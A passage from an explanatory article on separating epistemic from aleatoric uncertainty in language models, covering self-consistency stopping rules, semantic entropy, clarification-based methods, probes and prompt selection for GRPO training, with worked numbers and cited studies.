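| The current source still helps | Test loss falls clearly as the dataset grows | Collect more of the same data while it is worth its cost |
| The source lacks the missing information | A few labels from elsewhere improve predictions that more of the same data didn't | Use a different data source |
| The inputs don't determine the outcome | Independent outcomes for the same input vary as much as a good model predicts | Take new measurements |
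| The model is too simple or poorly trained | A larger model, or longer training, lowers test loss with the same data | Change the model or its training |
| No option is worth its cost | The expected benefit of every available step is below its price | Stop |

Checking the model first makes sense because it needs no new data. Someone who skips this check might mistake the model's error for noise and pay for new measurements when a better model would have been enough.

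If better models don't help, a small trial can show whether to change the data source or the measurements. *JUCAL* gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and adding the location could explain much of the difference. Suppose the lowest loss achievable with the current inputs is 0.60 nats and the model's loss is 0.61. More sales records of the same kind would reduce the loss by at most 0.01 nats per prediction. If recording the location for a few hundred houses lowers the test loss to 0.50, the reduction is 0.11 nats, eleven times that maximum.

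## Does the split work for language models?

A language model chooses each word or word fragment at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and someone who doubts an answer can easily ask again. More answers show what the model's probabilities are, but not whether those probabilities are right. The model doesn't learn from the extra answers, because its weights stay the same.

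### One hundred answers, evenly divided

Suppose someone asks a model the same question 100 times and gets each of two answers 50 times. Part of the uncertainty is sampling error, because 100 answers only approximate the model's probabilities. The rest may be ignorance, if the model hasn't learned the answer, or ambiguity, if the question has more than one right answer.

Sampling error shrinks like uncertainty about the newcomer's coin. The standard deviation of the model's true share for either option is 4.9 percentage points after 100 answers and 0.5 after 10,000. The entropy of the answers stays at about 0.693 nats.

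Reducing ignorance or ambiguity requires more information, which can come from asking the user what the question means or from retrieving a document and putting it in the model's prompt. The table shows what each step would do for three questions that all produce an even split. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the first question, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the third.

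| Question | 10,000 more answers | A clarifying question | A relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the series *The Office* end? | Still 50–50 | One year, once the user names the British or US series | Both years, so the answers may still divide |
| In what year did a certain village build its bridge? | Still 50–50 | Still 50–50 | The correct year |
| Who is one princess in *Frozen*? | Still 50–50 | Still 50–50 | Still 50–50, since both answers are right |

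The original 100 answers look the same in all three cases. A clarification adds an input that helps determine the outcome, as the inspector's record of the alloy does. A document is a new data source, like a label from input 1 in Young's problem.

### When to stop asking

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. As *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) explains, the samples estimate which answer the model is most likely to give. Rules for stopping early therefore deal with sampling error.

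*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023 for deciding when to stop sampling answers. The rule treats the two leading answers as the sides of a coin and calculates the probability a newcomer would assign to the current leader being the more likely side. Sampling stops once this probability passes a threshold, such as 95%. Four identical answers in a row give 96.9%, which is enough to stop. A tie at fifty votes each gives 50%, so sampling continues.

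Close votes can take many answers to settle. If the model's true split is 55–45, the leader's expected advantage reaches the 95% threshold after about 270 answers. For a 51–49 split, that takes about 6,800. The rule can also stop by accident, because the first four answers agree one time in eight when the true split is 50–50.

*BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing to answer when the system can't identify the most likely answer within its budget. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, also use the model's confidence in each answer to decide when to stop. Across five reasoning benchmarks, this reduced the average number of answers from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote.

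These savings are useful, but the vote can settle on a wrong answer. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the rule stops after four. *Position*, a critique of current methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, argues that most of these methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, so they miss errors it repeats consistently.

### Entropy over meanings

Before calculating the entropy of a model's answers, researchers have to decide which answers count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect made-up answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The procedure has three steps:

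1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if another language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose ten answers to a question about France's capital are "Paris" four times, "The capital is Paris" three times, "It's Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28 nats. Grouping the nine answers that mean Paris lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats.

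Semantic entropy removes differences in wording, but it doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity. It is 0.693 nats for all three questions in the table.

### Clarifying the question

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) tries to separate the two by changing the question. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "the British series" and "the US series". The target model then answers the question several times under each one. The entropy identity splits the total, with the clarification taking the place of the model:

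**total = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification**

This method's labels are the reverse of an ensemble's. Disagreement between answers under different clarifications counts as aleatoric because it comes from the question, and the remainder counts as epistemic. If the model always answers 2003 for the British series and 2013 for the US series, all 0.693 nats are aleatoric. For the village bridge, the answers stay divided under every clarification, so all 0.693 nats are epistemic. The method also labels the *Frozen* question epistemic, which is a mistake if the model can identify both princesses.

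Nahum and colleagues identify two further ways the answers can be misleading. A model that has information only about the US series may output 2013 under both clarifications, so the measured ambiguity is zero. A model may also give different answers for "the US series" and "the American series", which makes a clear question seem ambiguous.

They therefore leave out the answers. Their method generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If three of five clarifications refer to the US series and two to the British one, the estimate is 0.673 nats. They can also ask a language model how likely each interpretation is, since someone who asks about the ten-dollar bill probably means the US one.

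They tested the method on ambiguous questions about text, images and databases. It scored 63.3 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 60.9 for the best method that used answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The improvement is small, and both scores are low. The method improved more on efficiency, using 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Efficiency matters because such methods query a model many times, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes them as too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

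A drop in uncertainty after clarification can also help diagnose the cause of the uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification lowered Llama3-8B's uncertainty score from 1.869 to 1.176 in cases where the diagnosis was ambiguity. Most of the measured uncertainty remained, so a model can have other reasons to be uncertain even when a question is ambiguous.

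### Repeating an answer to the model

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which means asking a model a question, adding its answer to the prompt as a possible answer, and asking again. The added answer shouldn't change the model's probabilities if they are already correct, but it may if they aren't. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, but seeing either one raises that answer's probability to 90%. The mutual information between the first and second answers is then 0.368 nats, which serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

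This method resembles the one Johnson and colleagues used with pairs of expert answers, but their network learned from real pairs how much to rely on one answer when predicting the other. An ordinary language model hasn't had this training. It might repeat an answer simply because the answer is in the prompt, or ignore it even when unsure. Tomov and colleagues cite research on conflicts between prompts and stored knowledge as evidence that models don't behave as the method assumes.

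### Reading uncertainty from gradients

Grünefeld and colleagues extend their gradient method to a whole answer by averaging over its tokens. This extension needs only one answer and was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared it with, which generate several.

They tested whether the estimates could identify wrong answers from four language models, where a score of 0.5 is again chance. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the epistemic estimate scored 0.52, the aleatoric estimate 0.60 and the two combined 0.61. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored higher, at 0.69. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the combined estimate scored highest at 0.63, compared with 0.55 for self-judgement and 0.54 for semantic entropy.

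The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the two estimates contain different information, since the aleatoric estimate alone scored 0.60. But the epistemic estimate has an unknown scale that differs between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on estimates from three models, it did no better than chance at finding the fourth model's errors.

### Questions with several right answers

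Most tests of these methods use questions with one right answer, so they don't show how the methods perform on ambiguous questions. Tomov and colleagues built two datasets of questions with more than one right answer, taking 468 and 2,553 questions from the existing collections MAQA and AmbigQA. They estimated how likely each right answer should be by counting how often the corresponding fact appears in Wikipedia. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 statements for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%.

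They measured a model's true epistemic uncertainty as its excess log loss relative to these probabilities. Each method's score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher excess loss. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, except for the last row, which combines three different language models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
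|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Entropy weighted towards relevant words | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe of internal activity | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Tomov and colleagues trained probes, which are small predictors, to estimate excess loss from a language model's internal activity. Across all six models, the probes scored 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.49 to 0.65 on the MAQA questions and 0.56 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA questions. They call the results on both new datasets close to random, which fits the MAQA scores better than the AmbigQA scores. No score on either dataset would be good enough to rely on for a single question. The models had 8 to 14 billion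 parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

A model that predicts 50–50 between two answers has no excess loss if both are right and equally likely, but an excess loss of 0.693 nats if only one is right. An estimate based only on the model's probabilities can't distinguish these cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every possible prediction. When every question has one right answer, a divided prediction always means excess loss, which is partly why the methods do so well on TriviaQA.

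They extend the argument to ensembles. If half the members are certain of one answer and half of the other, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, but the averaged prediction has zero excess loss if the true split is even. This proves that mutual information can misstate the excess loss on a particular question. It can still be useful on average, because for a Bayesian learner with the right prior it equals the expected excess loss. The ensemble's low scores are stronger evidence that these particular models don't represent the posterior of such a learner.

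A larger concern is that excess loss includes any difference between how often a model gives an answer and how often Wikipedia states the fact. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" 95% of the time and "Anna" 5% of the time. Its excess loss is 0.39 nats, although both answers are right and the model may know both princesses well. Tomov and colleagues found that their counts closely agreed with two other text collections for most questions, but that doesn't show that a knowledgeable model should match the counts.

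Later work has found partial remedies. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a signal of whether the question is ambiguous. Its models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and these may not exist for a new subject. Tomov and colleagues suggest training language models differently, for instance on pairs of answers, as Johnson and colleagues did.

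### When "epistemic" means confident

Some papers use the same two words for how confident an answer sounds. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer "epistemic" if the model states a confidence above 0.5 and "aleatoric" if it states 0.5 or less. They also had a language model sort wrong answers into these categories from the reasoning, ignoring the stated confidence.

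After a model was trained to report its confidence more accurately, the "epistemic" share of its errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. Its accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, but it expressed more doubt when it was wrong. That doubt is useful for deciding when to look something up, though a reader who took "epistemic" in its usual sense would wrongly conclude that most of the errors had become unavoidable.

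### Which prompts can still teach the model?

Repeated answers can improve a model when a training method uses them to change its weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the prompt provides no learning signal.

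If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers includes both kinds is

**1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ**

If a model gives eight independent answers, each correct with probability p, the chance that they include both right and wrong answers is 99.2% when p is 0.5 but only 33.7% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. This random variation is useful, unlike the noise on a television, because it comes from the model's own choices, which training can change.

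*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) separates this variation from ignorance of the success rate. Someone who has never tried a prompt might estimate its success rate at 50%, but the model may always solve it or always fail. Averaging over every possible rate gives a 77.8% chance of a mixed group. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is still 50%, but the chance of a mixed group is 99.0%. The method therefore gives priority to the prompt whose success rate is better known, whereas a learner seeking information about success rates would choose the untried one.

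To get initial estimates, they had a smaller model attempt every prompt. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 maths problems. Over 16 runs, the initial estimates reduced the share of groups without a learning signal in the first ten steps by 55%, compared with the same method starting from no information. Final accuracy didn't clearly change. They also combined the method with dynamic sampling, which generates extra groups and discards those without a signal. The combination needed 10.6% fewer answers for the same average accuracy of 60.5%. This saved about 875 answers per run, but the smaller model had to generate 4,000 answers to produce the estimates, so the benefit depends partly on reusing the estimates.

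A prompt's success rate also changes as the model learns, so old evidence goes out of date. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, multiply the earlier counts of successes and failures by a factor below 1 before adding new ones. If the factor is 0.5 and each update adds eight answers, the estimate is never more certain than one based on 16 answers from an unchanging model. Some epistemic uncertainty about the success rate therefore remains however long training lasts, which is appropriate while the rate keeps changing.

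Their method samples a success rate for each prompt from that prompt's posterior and trains on the prompts whose sampled rates are closest to 50%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached an average accuracy of 51.8% on five maths benchmarks after 737,000 answers. Dynamic sampling reached 52.0% but needed 2.9 million answers, while random choice reached 48.6% with 737,000. But the method has to build up a history first. In a comparison by Sha and colleagues with three short runs per method, 42.5% of its groups in the first ten steps had no learning signal, versus 37.9% for random choice.

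Both methods can detect when a prompt has stopped being useful for the current model. Under the formula from Sha and colleagues, an untried prompt has a 77.8% chance of producing a mixed group, which falls to 47.1% after eight correct answers and 24.2% after 24. The chance also falls to 24.2% after 24 wrong answers, although the model has probably mastered the first prompt and may find the second useful once it improves. Neither study tested a rule for deciding when to end training.

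Early progress can also be a poor guide to which prompts are worth keeping. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compared training on prompts whose text the model predicted well with training on prompts it predicted poorly. The predictable prompts produced larger early gains in reward and sooner reached the point where every answer was correct. But by the end of training, the model trained on the less predictable prompts did better on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems.
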